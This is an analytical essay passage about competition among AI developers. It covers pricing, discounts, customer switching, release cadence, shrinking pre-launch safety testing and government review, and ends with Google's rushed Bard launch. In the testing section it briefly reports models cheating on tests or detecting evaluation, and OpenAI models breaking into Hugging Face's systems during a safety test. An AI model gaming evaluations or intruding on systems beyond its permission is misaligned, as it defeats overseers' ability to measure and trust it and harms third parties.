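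Delaying launches could cost much more. Anthropic's average monthly revenue rose by about $1.8 billion between the second and third quarters, or $0.6 billion a month. If all of that growth depended on new models, launching each one a month later would lower revenue by about $0.6 billion a month, or about $7 billion over a year. This is an upper estimate, since some of the growth would have happened with the older models. Still, Anthropic has a much stronger financial reason to shorten a month of testing than to cut its safety researchers' compute, unless their use of those chips delays something more profitable.

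### Google and Meta don't need the money

If large bills were the main reason for moving fast, Google and Meta should be under less pressure. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of about $132 billion in 2025, and Meta made about $60 billion, both mostly from advertising. Alphabet's profit was almost twice Anthropic's commitments for the next 12 months. Neither company needs next year's revenue from its AI models to survive. When business customers choose Claude over Gemini, Google recovers some of the money it loses because it owns part of Anthropic and is also one of its suppliers.

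Yet both companies have kept spending heavily on new models. They may be trying to protect their profits. People who ask a chatbot to recommend a hotel may not search for one on Google, where hotels pay to appear, so falling behind in AI could damage Google's main source of income. Executives at both companies may also believe, as Anthropic's do, that the first company to automate AI research will be very hard to catch. Either reason would give a rich company reason to hurry, even if it could easily pay for its compute.

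## Prices, discounts and switching: what a lead is worth

When a rival releases a better or cheaper model, a developer can lose customers, cut its prices to keep them, or both. The damage depends largely on how easily customers can switch. If switching takes an afternoon, a lead lasts only until a rival's next good release. A developer whose customers would need a year to switch has time to catch up, because they will put up with a slightly worse model for a while.

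### How buyers responded to prices and new models

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied what businesses bought through OpenRouter and through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. To measure the response to price, they compared companies that host the same open-weight model, because differences in use between them are more likely to come from price than from quality. The estimated price elasticity was −1.11. At that elasticity, a host that cuts its price by 10 percent sells about 12 percent more tokens (0.9 to the power −1.11 is 1.12), so its revenue rises by only about 1 percent.

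Total demand for AI should respond less to price than this estimate suggests, because a host that cuts its price takes some of its extra business from other hosts, and OpenRouter's software automatically sends some requests to cheaper hosts. The estimate also doesn't cover Claude, GPT or Gemini, whose prices hardly vary between sellers. Across all the models on OpenRouter, *State of AI* found that a 10 percent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use, but that comparison probably understates the effect of price, since expensive models are often better.

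Buyers moved to new models quickly. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 accounted for about 60 percent of use, and none of them had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point that year.

Not every launch took customers from rivals. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of the previous Sonnet fell almost as much as use of the new one rose, while Demirer and colleagues saw little effect on OpenAI's and Google's models. In *Demand for LLMs*, an earlier study of the same market, Fradkin (2025) noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens, against $1.25 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without its reasoning mode, it also scored lower on a coding test, at 60 percent against Gemini's 73. It still remained the more popular of the two. Google initially limited how much developers could use Gemini 2.5 Pro,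 which may explain part of this, but some customers evidently preferred Claude for reasons the test didn't measure.

OpenRouter's customers are mostly start-ups and app developers, while Azure's are more often established companies. In mid-2025, slightly more than half of Azure's customers used a single model in a given month, and most of the others used one model for over 90 percent of their work. But Azure sold mainly OpenAI's models at the time, so a company that used only one model there could also have been buying Claude elsewhere.

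### OpenAI's discounts in autumn 2026

Most of what outsiders know about the recent contest for business customers comes from one report, The Information's *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity*, published on 24 October 2026. Parekh summarises its main cases:

| Customer | What OpenAI offered | What the customer did |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, a coding app | More than 30% off, on a contract worth over $100 million a year | Moved most of its AI spending from Anthropic to OpenAI |
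| Rippling, a maker of HR software | Lower prices | Cut Anthropic's share of its coding work from 57% in May to 18% in October, and raised OpenAI's from 16% to 52% |
| DataCamp, a training company | 40% off, if it used Codex instead of Claude Code | Had not decided by late October |
| Atomicwork, which automates IT support | Free credits | Began training new engineers on Codex, though it still expected to spend far more on Claude Code |
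| A US bank | Twice as many ChatGPT accounts for the same $40,000 a year | Stayed with ChatGPT after starting to move some work to Claude |

Replit had planned to stay with Anthropic, but Anthropic would extend an earlier discount only if Replit promised to spend more. Replit changed its code within hours and its products within days, less time than it had taken to negotiate its previous Anthropic contract.

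Replit resells AI to its own users, so it cares more about price than most customers do. If a reseller takes in $100 from its users and pays $70 for tokens, a 30 percent discount cuts its token bill to $49 and raises what it keeps by 70 percent, from $30 to $51. Getting that discount takes a few hours of programming.

The DataCamp offer shows that list prices can matter more than discounts. DataCamp's chief executive expected to save 80 to 90 percent if the 40 percent discount also covered the company's own product. For savings that large, OpenAI's models would have to cost between a sixth and a third of what DataCamp pays Anthropic for the same work, even before the discount.

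These cases are mostly customers that OpenAI won or courted, so they can't show how common switching is. Replit's $100 million contract equals about 0.15 percent of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue. The reported reasons for moving were price, free credits and engineering support, and did not include safety.

### Why not match the discount?

Parekh says Anthropic told its partners that its gross margin on the models it already sells is about 75 percent. At that margin, a $100 sale would leave $75 after the cost of serving the customer. A 30 percent discount would reduce that to $45, so matching OpenAI's offer to Replit would still have been profitable.

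A discount for one large customer encourages others to ask for the same. If Anthropic had to give all of them 30 percent off, its gross profit would fall by 40 percent. Holding its price would be better unless it lost more than 40 percent of its sales as a result. When chips are scarce, Anthropic also loses less by letting a customer go, since it can sell the same capacity to someone else.

OpenAI has less room to fund discounts from profit, because it projected compute costs well above its revenue for 2026. It is paying for market share with investors' money. Its contracts are also more forgiving. Big customers of both companies commit to spending a certain amount in exchange for lower prices. Anthropic ends the discount once a customer reaches the limit in its contract, according to Parekh, while OpenAI gives customers time to renegotiate.

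Anthropic responded partly with a new model. 凤凰网's *曝OpenAI拿下超6.7亿年单* (2026), a Chinese account of the same contest, reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September at prices 20 percent below those of Opus 5. OpenAI had overtaken Anthropic in customer spending on OpenRouter, but by mid-October customers there were spending about twice as much on Anthropic's models as on OpenAI's. Nobody can tell how much of this reversal came from the better model and how much from the lower price. The Information's *Anthropic Is Pushing New Products, and Big Discounts* reports that by 19 November Anthropic was offering large discounts of its own.

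### What $200 a month buys

Competition for subscribers has produced even bigger discounts, which the companies advertise as usage limits. Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026) tested these limits for the research firm SemiAnalysis in *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI*. They sent each model repeated requests that used mostly one type of token, such as text the model writes or text it has already stored, and measured how far the plan's usage meter moved. From this they calculated how much use each plan allowed and what that use would cost through the API.

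Parekh reports that OpenAI's $200 plan bought about $2,897 worth of GPT-6 Astra, its top model. Anthropic's $200 plan bought about $2,485 worth of its premium model, Fable 5.1, but that used only half the plan because Anthropic caps Fable separately. Among cheaper models for everyday work, subscribers got about five times as much value from Anthropic's Opus 5.5 as from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

Companies can sell subscriptions this cheaply because most people use only a fraction of their allowance, and serving them costs much less than the API price. *OpenAI和Anthropic的订阅模式正在暴露出尖锐的成本压力* (科技刀哥, 2026) reports an earlier SemiAnalysis test in which a $200 plan bought up to about $8,000 of use at API prices from Anthropic, or $14,000 from OpenAI. SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic would break even when a subscriber used about 10 percent of the allowance, and OpenAI at 5.7 percent. Both work out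 to about $800 of use for $200, which implies that serving a customer costs a quarter of the API price. That would be a 75 percent margin, the figure Anthropic reportedly gave its partners.

If that ratio still holds, a subscriber who uses a full $2,897 allowance on Astra costs OpenAI about $724. If one subscriber in five does this and the other four each use a tenth of their allowance, OpenAI spends about $1,014 to serve all five and takes in $1,000. It would make money if heavy users were slightly rarer.

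Valuing subscribers' tokens at API prices also overstates how much revenue the companies give up. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, Willison calculated that his two $100 plans had given him $2,180 worth of tokens in 30 days, but he might have used far less at full price. He also found that large companies were paying API prices. An AI company can therefore offer individuals a good deal and charge their employers much more, and a programmer who likes Claude Code at home may ask for it at work.

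Megalaa and colleagues regard the subscription plans as marketing. They attribute part of Codex's recent growth to OpenAI's habit of resetting users' limits early, and write that the resets forced Anthropic to abandon cuts it had planned to its own subscriptions. Such marketing uses a lot of compute. SemiAnalysis estimated that subscriptions brought in 10 percent of Anthropic's revenue but could use more than 40 percent of the compute that serves customers. According to Anthropic's accounts, the revenue share was about 21 percent for the first nine months of the year, so SemiAnalysis's revenue estimate was too low and its compute estimate may also be well off.

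The fivefold gap probably didn't last long. On 29 October OpenAI doubled the coding allowance on its $100 and $500 plans and cancelled a planned cut to the $200 plan. At about the same time, Anthropic removed the five-hour usage limit from its verified $200 accounts, according to 凤凰网.

### How quickly a lead loses its price

The price of a fixed level of capability falls fast. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) cites estimates of a tenfold fall each year from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and a thirteenfold fall from the research group Epoch AI, although these date from 2024 and 2025. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of models as good as the original GPT-4 fell even faster, by a factor of 1,000 in two years.

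A tenfold annual fall in price is about 17 percent a month. At that rate, if a developer can charge $10 for a level of capability that only its model has, the going price for that level will be about $5.60 after three months and $3.20 after six. A developer that stopped improving its models would therefore have to keep cutting its prices or lose the customers who care about price.

Yet businesses on OpenRouter paid about the same average price per token throughout 2025, because they kept moving to better models. On Demirer and colleagues' capability index, the score of the model behind the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44. Frontier developers rarely cut the price of an existing model that year. They usually launched a successor at a similar price, and customers switched to it. A developer therefore had to keep releasing better models to keep charging the same price, which is a reason to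 hurry even if no single launch wins many customers from a rival.

Open-weight models add to this pressure. Demirer and colleagues found that they cost almost 90 percent less than closed models of similar measured capability. The companies that host them also compete with one another on price. Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI* that open-weight models can limit what everyone else charges without winning much of the market. In October, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which runs on two desktop computers. It had launched a stronger, closed model three days earlier.

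That limit on prices is fairly loose at the top of the market. The open-weight share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 25 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent in August, then fell back to 25 percent by December as customers adopted a cheap closed model from xAI. Many buyers pay several times more for a closed model, perhaps because they value support and privacy or because the tests miss real differences in quality. Others use a frontier model for hard problems and a cheaper one for routine work, so a frontier developer's lead is worth something to them only on the hard problems.

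Some of the lowest prices may also be temporary. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that they are below the cost of serving customers, while OpenAI and Anthropic defend higher prices for their best models. Such prices could rise again if investors stop subsidizing them.

### Why Anthropic's growth slowed

Anthropic's slowdown in the third quarter of 2026 looks sharper month by month than in its quarterly results. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, estimated that the company barely grew from July to September. 赵, in *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”*, reports a calculation based on Anthropic's annualised revenue of $65 billion in late July, which puts growth in August and September at between 3.4 and 6.6 percent a month, compared with about 33 percent a month earlier in the year. These estimates rely on one rounded figure, so small errors in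 it could change them substantially.

Weaker relative quality is a plausible cause. Mowshowitz blames three unpopular models, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and an impressive rival, OpenAI's Astra. App developers also told The Information that OpenAI's recent models competed better with Anthropic's. By late October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Opus 5.5 at 58 and GPT-6 Astra at 57 on its general index. With models that close, a 30 percent discount is hard to turn down. Replit and Rippling moved to save money, but might not have if OpenAI's models had been clearly worse.

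Lower prices directly account for only a small part of the slowdown. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) puts the effect of price cuts and discounts at $600 million. Adding that back would raise third-quarter growth from 47 to 52 percent, still far below the second quarter's 144 percent. The cheaper Opus 5.5 was on sale for only the last nine days of the quarter, so its price should affect the fourth quarter more.

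A shortage of compute may also limit what a lead is worth. *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle* (Asplund, 2026) describes a pattern in which Anthropic or OpenAI launches the best model, attracts more customers than it can serve, and has to slow the service or tighten its limits. Software developers then go back to the other company. This happened to Anthropic with Opus 4.6 in spring 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 benefited. Until a company in this position has more chips, it may gain little from an even better model. Anthropic's $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter suggests that it was still short of planned capacity, but also that it could get more if it paid for it.

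Besides the summer, Mowshowitz mentions Fable's data-retention terms, which caused problems for some customers. Growth rates also tend to fall as a company gets larger.

If quality was the main problem, a better model should have brought customers back, and that apparently happened on OpenRouter. But OpenRouter's customers switch more easily than most, so Anthropic's fourth-quarter results will be a better test, though Opus 5.5's lower price and the November discounts will make them harder to interpret.

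### Market shares that don't agree

Surveys of market share measure different things, so they don't easily show who is winning. According to the website The State of AI, the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated in 2025 that Anthropic received 40 percent of what businesses spent on language models, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. Menlo owns part of Anthropic, so it gains if customers and investors believe Anthropic is ahead.

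Ramp, which provides corporate payment cards, counts how many of its customers pay for each developer's products. In April 2026, 34.4 percent paid Anthropic and 32.3 percent paid OpenAI. The Deep View's *OpenAI leads SMB as Anthropic wins enterprise* covers an earlier count, in which OpenAI led Anthropic by 36.8 percent to 16.7 percent, and notes that Ramp is especially popular with start-ups and small businesses. Google probably does better than Ramp's data suggest, because many companies get Gemini with their office software.

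Both kinds of survey could be accurate and still give different results. If nine small firms each pay OpenAI $1,000 a year and one bank pays Anthropic $1 million, OpenAI has 90 percent of the customers and less than 1 percent of the money. A count of customers can also miss a move like Rippling's, since Rippling still pays both companies.

### How hard is it to leave?

How hard it is to switch suppliers depends on what a customer has built. A company that uses a model for important work may have spent months adjusting its instructions and connecting the model to its own software. It has to test a replacement on the same work, and its security staff may have to approve the new supplier. It may also have promised to spend a minimum amount with the old one.

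A company that spends $1 million a year on Claude would save $300,000 a year by switching to a rival that is 30 percent cheaper. If moving costs $150,000 in engineers' time, the company recovers that in six months. A company that spends $100,000 a year would need five years to recover the same cost. Large buyers therefore have more reason to switch, unless their systems are also much harder to move.

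Claude Code is the best evidence that customers stay. Bratton reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models* that its dominance was proving hard to overcome, even though usage-based pricing had sharply raised customers' costs. The Stack predicts in *OpenAI's fight to win back developers* that large companies will eventually settle on a standard set of tools, as they have with other software, but also notes that programmers readily moved from GitHub Copilot to Cursor and then to Claude Code. Claude Code became dominant within months because customers switched to it, and it could lose them the same way.

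Customers can also use the possibility of leaving to get a better price. The US bank in The Information's report had only begun to move work to Claude when OpenAI doubled its accounts at no extra charge. Low switching costs can therefore reduce a developer's revenue even when few customers leave. They also make a lost customer easier to win back.

Contracts matter most when a developer is deciding whether to delay a launch. Suppose a customer spends $10 million a month on whichever model is best, and a developer spends an extra month testing a model that would win the customer's business. If the customer can switch at any time, the delay costs the developer $10 million in sales. If the customer signs a one-year contract with a rival during that month, the delay costs $120 million. Anthropic's push for multi-year contracts would protect it from rivals' launches once customers have signed,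 but the push also makes a late launch more expensive whenever a large contract is up for renewal.

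## Release dates and testing time: what the records show

If developers can lose a large contract for a year by launching late, the records should show more frequent launches and shorter testing. Launch dates are public, but outsiders usually learn how long testing lasted only when an evaluator or a journalist reports it.

### Launches from 2023 to 2026

The table lists models that were a developer's best, or close to it, on the day they came out.

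| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (March), GPT-4 Turbo (November) | GPT-4o (May), o1 (September) | GPT-4.5 (27 February), o3 (16 April), GPT-5 (7 August), GPT-5.1 (12 November), GPT-5.2 (11 December) |
| Anthropic | Claude (March), Claude 2 (July), Claude 2.1 (November) | Claude 3 (March), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June), improved 3.5 Sonnet (October) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 February), Claude 4 (22 May), Opus 4.1 (5 August), Sonnet 4.5 (29 September), Opus 4.5 (24 November) |
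| Google | PaLM 2 (May), Gemini 1.0 (December) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (February), Gemini 2.0 Flash (December) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (25 March), Gemini 3 Pro (18 November) |
| xAI | Grok 1 (November) | Grok 1.5 (May), Grok 2 (August) | Grok 3 (17 February), Grok 4 (9 July), Grok 4.1 (17 November) |
| Meta | Llama 2 (July) | Llama 3 (April), Llama 3.1 (July) | Llama 4 (5 April) |

OpenAI and Anthropic together launched five of these models in 2023, five in 2024 and ten in 2025. The other three developers launched four, six and six in the same years. Of the five, OpenAI and Anthropic depend most on selling their models, so the pattern fits the idea that commercial pressure sped up their releases. Some of the rise comes from modest updates such as Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.1, but without such updates the two companies' total still rises from four in 2024 to seven in 2025.

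Anthropic sped up again in 2026. It released five Opus models between early February and 22 September, or about one every eight weeks. Claude 3 had come nearly eight months after Claude 2, with one update in between. Chinese developers can be just as quick. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, less than four weeks after V3.

A company can launch more often without being less careful. If it replaces one big improvement a year with five small ones, each new model has fewer new abilities to test. But outside evaluators have to run their tests again for each release.

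### Six months for GPT-4, days for o3

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days. The article, which Goldbach (2025) reproduces in *Need Longer AI Testing Time*, draws on eight people familiar with the company's tests. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its launch, while some testers of o3, a model designed for complex reasoning, had less than a week. People familiar with the matter blamed competitive pressure for the cut. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

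OpenAI had promised to train special versions of its models to find out how much they could help with misuse, such as making a virus spread more easily. The Financial Times' sources also complained that it had done this only in a limited way, with an older model. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* notes that o3-mini's safety report gave such a result only for the older GPT-4o. The Financial Times' sources said, too, that testers worked on versions that OpenAI changed before launch.

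OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. It said there was no agreed method for the special training and that it was confident in its own. It called the versions it tested "basically identical" to the ones it launched. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The sources were anonymous, and the comparison is between the longest test and the shortest. Swan's *Safety Versus Profits* reports that the evaluator METR had three weeks with o3, though METR warned that more thorough work would probably reveal more. The months before GPT-4's launch were also unusual because OpenAI had no close rival on the market and testers were still working out how to test such a model. Testing time would probably have fallen somewhat even without competition.

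### Can a shorter test be just as good?

If a test has 500 tasks and a person needs 15 minutes to run and grade each one, the test takes 125 hours, or about three working weeks. A program that runs the tasks at the same time and grades them to the same standard could finish overnight without weakening the test. Using some of the saved time to run each task several times would make the test stronger.

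Automation helps less when testers don't yet know what to look for. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious problems, because they usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed for technical reasons. Some faults also take time to appear. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) gives the examples of faults that emerge in long tasks, in models with memory and in large groups of agents working together.

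OpenAI's reply could therefore be true of its routine tests even if its search for new dangers had gaps. To judge this, outsiders would need to know how many tasks the company ran, how often it repeated them and how many hours experts spent with the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes its outside testers' work and contracts but does not report how long they had with each model.

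Longer tests have drawbacks besides lost sales. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer's staff have to supervise the tests, and that a model may change so much over several weeks that the version tested differs from the one the public gets.

### Testing time after the Financial Times report

The few published testing periods have lengthened at some times and shortened at others. METR received an early version of GPT-4.5 a week before launch. For GPT-5, released just over five months later, METR had four weeks. The periods for the two Claude models below come from Charnock and colleagues.

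| Model | Launch | Outsiders' time with the model before launch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Six months |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | One week for METR |
| o3 | April 2025 | Three weeks for METR, less than one for some others |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | One week |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Four weeks for METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | One week or less |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The four weeks that outside testers had with GPT-5 roughly meet that standard. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 came out after the code, and its outside testers had about a quarter of that time. So OpenAI is not the only developer to allow short tests, and Anthropic, despite its reputation for caution, did not give its testers more time than OpenAI did.

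Almost nothing comparable is public about Google, Meta and xAI. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 12 evaluations that METR did in partnership with a developer between March 2023 and September 2026, and all of them covered models from OpenAI or Anthropic. METR now publishes its reports sooner after a model's release than it used to. Its report on GPT-4o came out almost three months after the model, and its report on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out more than four months after. For o3, GPT-5 and Opus 5.5, it published on launch day.

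OpenAI has also given outsiders deeper access. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final version of the model, another version without the usual safeguards, and the model's unedited reasoning. Even so, METR found that its measurement depended heavily on how it chose to analyse the results. OpenAI also had the right to approve the report before publication.

### Too few days and too little compute

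In July 2026, testers again reported shrinking test periods, with some saying they got days with a new model instead of weeks (Axios, *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and the developer limits the number of requests, so they reach the limit before they can finish a large test.

Tests are becoming more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder cybersecurity test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw costs between $50,000 and $100,000, so buying 20 for a test would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it. Models also increasingly cheat on tests or detect that they are being tested, so evaluators need more time to reach the same confidence in their results.

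Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says many of these problems arise because companies give access voluntarily. Evaluators have to stay on good terms with the companies, so they are in a weak position to demand more time. This makes outside testing easy to cut when a launch is urgent. However, the testers in Axios' report describe only their own side, and some of the time pressure comes from the models' growing abilities.

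Some evaluators want to start testing earlier. A longer wait before launch does not prevent harm that a model causes while it is still inside the company. In the week before the Axios article, for example, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. OpenAI said in September that outside groups could assess its models during training, but named no partner and set no terms of access, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*.

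### Safety reports that came late or not at all

Developers usually publish a safety report with a new model, describing how they tested it and what they found. In the spring of 2025, several did not. Swan lists the cases:

- Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after making the model available.
- Meta's report on Llama 4 was vague.
- xAI had published nothing on Grok 3.
- OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, on the grounds that the model was not at the frontier.

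xAI later published a report on Grok 4, about six weeks after that model's launch in July 2025.

Companies with very different finances had these lapses. Google and Meta could easily have paid for a report or waited a few weeks for one, so a shortage of money can't be the reason. A late report is weak evidence that testing was rushed. A company may finish the tests and not write them up, because customers can start paying for a model without reading about its dangers. But outsiders can't tell whether a test was finished or skipped until the report appears.

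California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a report when they launch a new frontier model, but it doesn't require them to let outsiders test the model first.

A report can also be published on time but be unconvincing. Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports that cover its models as a group. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report on AI speeding up AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

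METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the August report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July, and by then Anthropic had released Opus 5.5. When a company releases a model every eight weeks, an outside review can come too late to affect a launch.

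### Do rivals launch at the same time?

Developers that hurry to beat one another might launch at around the same time. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, predicts this from an economic model of two companies that each choose a launch date. Their products improve with time, but whoever launches first gets the larger share of the market. In Qi's example, where that share is 70 percent, a company with no rival would launch at time 2.40, when its product has reached 91 percent of the best possible quality. Two competing companies would both launch at time 0.38, when their products have reached 32 percent.

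The example doesn't support the prediction. If both companies launch at 0.38, they split the market and each earns about 0.15. A company that let its rival launch first and waited until 2.40 would get only 30 percent of the market, but it would earn about 0.21 because its product would be much better. With these numbers, the second company should wait, and launches should be spread out.

Qi's best real example is November 2025, when xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all launched models. The launches spanned 12 days, from GPT-5.1 on 12 November to Opus 4.5 on 24 November, not the six days Qi gives. The preprint's earlier examples, GPT-4, the first Gemini and Claude 3, were released months apart.

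The 2025 dates in the table of launches allow a rough check of Qi's prediction. Nine of the 16 launches that year came within a week of a rival's, compared with about six if each had fallen on a random day. The difference fits the prediction but is small enough to be luck. The result also depends on which models count, and adding Chinese developers would make launches this close together more common.

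Nobody appears to have published a proper test of whether companies time their launches in response to one another. Researchers would need to decide in advance which models to include, cover several years and all the leading developers, and compare the real dates with thousands of shuffled ones that keep each company's usual gap between launches. They would also have to allow for conferences, holidays and the arrival of new chips, any of which could lead several companies to launch in the same month independently.

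Even if release dates clustered strongly, that would not show that any company had cut a test short, because a company might have held a finished model back until a rival released one. To tell the difference, researchers would need internal records of when each model was ready, when the company first planned to launch it and how much testing it dropped. Outsiders have such details for only a few launches.

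### Faster research without more rivalry

Better research tools can also shorten the time between launches. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of how much AI speeds up a developer's research. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on models, computing and staffing.

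METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic had been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The central estimate was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, based on an index that combines results on many benchmarks. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

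*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, or roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the central estimate.

Outsiders can't properly assess the acceleration because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it removed information that could speed up other developers. Rivalry therefore limits what the public can learn about the acceleration, whether or not it helped cause it.

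AI must speed up individual researchers' work by much more than it speeds up overall progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this study, notes that progress comes from more training compute as well as better methods, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast for AI to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally and AI speeds up only the work, it must speed up that work by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten times because the easiest discoveries would run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate the speedup in their work at about 12 times, though people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

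Suppose a developer launches a model whenever it has improved by a certain amount, which used to take 16 weeks. If research becomes twice as fast, the developer will launch every eight weeks without having become any less careful. A four-week test that used to take up a quarter of the time between launches will then take up half of it, so the same test will be harder to fit in.

The timing rules this out as an explanation for much of the earlier record. METR dates Anthropic's acceleration from October 2025 and thinks that causes other than AI probably mattered in its first months. By then, the Financial Times report was six months old, and OpenAI and Anthropic had made seven of their ten launches of 2025. Competition could explain those earlier changes, and so could a technical advance. In 2024, developers learned to improve a finished model greatly by training it to reason, which takes less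 time than building a new one.

Launch dates also lag behind research. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses a chart in METR's study to compare the models available to most Anthropic employees with those available to the public. Between late February and late September 2026, the internal models led by an average of about five points on the index. A record of launches therefore omits work that may already be speeding up the next model.

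### When the government delays a launch

In the summer of 2026, US government action became a reason for slower launches. An executive order in June set up a voluntary arrangement that gives officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. A Lawfare analysis in October called the result a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

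In the next case, Stan (2026) reported on 26 June in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that officials had asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6 and would approve access customer by customer, because of security concerns. OpenAI limited the first release.

These interventions make the 2026 record harder to interpret, because a longer gap between launches that summer could reflect an official request instead of a company's own caution. They also did not apply equally to all developers. For two weeks Anthropic could not sell its best models while OpenAI faced no comparable limit, so customers that needed a frontier model had a reason to switch. The interventions restricted sales but not research. Brinton's average gap between Anthropic's internal and public models is 5.4 points after accounting for Fable's withdrawal.

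The rules for the voluntary reviews were still secret in September. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the big companies had read the rules in a preview that largely left out open-source developers. A company that knows what officials will ask for can prepare its tests early and lose less time.

A waiting period could even make AI models worse. In Qi's economic model, companies respond to a compulsory wait by submitting their models earlier, so that they still launch on the same date. If the wait is half as long as the time they would otherwise spend on development, quality at launch falls from 32 percent to 17 percent of the maximum. This happens only if companies must stop improving a model once they submit it. If they can keep working on it, they launch later, with a better model. Qi also assumes that a better model is always safer, which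 is doubtful when the main worry is what a very capable model can do.

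## Launches brought forward in response to rivals

Leaked memos, unhappy staff or developers' own reviews have revealed what happened inside companies around a few launches. Four of these episodes involve Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the evidence that the company was responding to a rival is much stronger in some than in others.

### Google after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google already had a conversational model, LaMDA, but had not offered the public a chatbot. SiliconANGLE (2022) described Google's executives as publicly cautious about new AI features. Google also had its search business to protect.

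Google declared a "code red" within three weeks of ChatGPT's launch, according to The Mainstream's *Sundar Pichai recalls Google’s ‘code red’ moment as ChatGPT shook the company*. 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT* cites a New York Times report that the company moved staff from research, trust and safety, and other departments to build AI products in time for a conference in May. Google also asked its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for help, Tabahriti reported in *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*. The Decoder's *ChatGPT success unsettles Google* cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that every Google service with more than a billion users had to include generative AI within months.

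Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT appeared, and opened it to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March. Promotional material for Bard included a wrong answer about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in stock market value in a day.

Nobody disputes that ChatGPT caused Google's code red, and there is some evidence that Google relaxed its safety review. In January 2023 The New York Times reported that Google was setting up a faster process, called "Green Lane", for reviewing whether its AI was fair and ethical. In April Bloomberg reported that Google's head of AI governance, Jen Gennai, had overruled colleagues whose risk assessment found that Bard was not ready. Gennai replied that she had added to their list of risks and passed the decision to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental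 launch.

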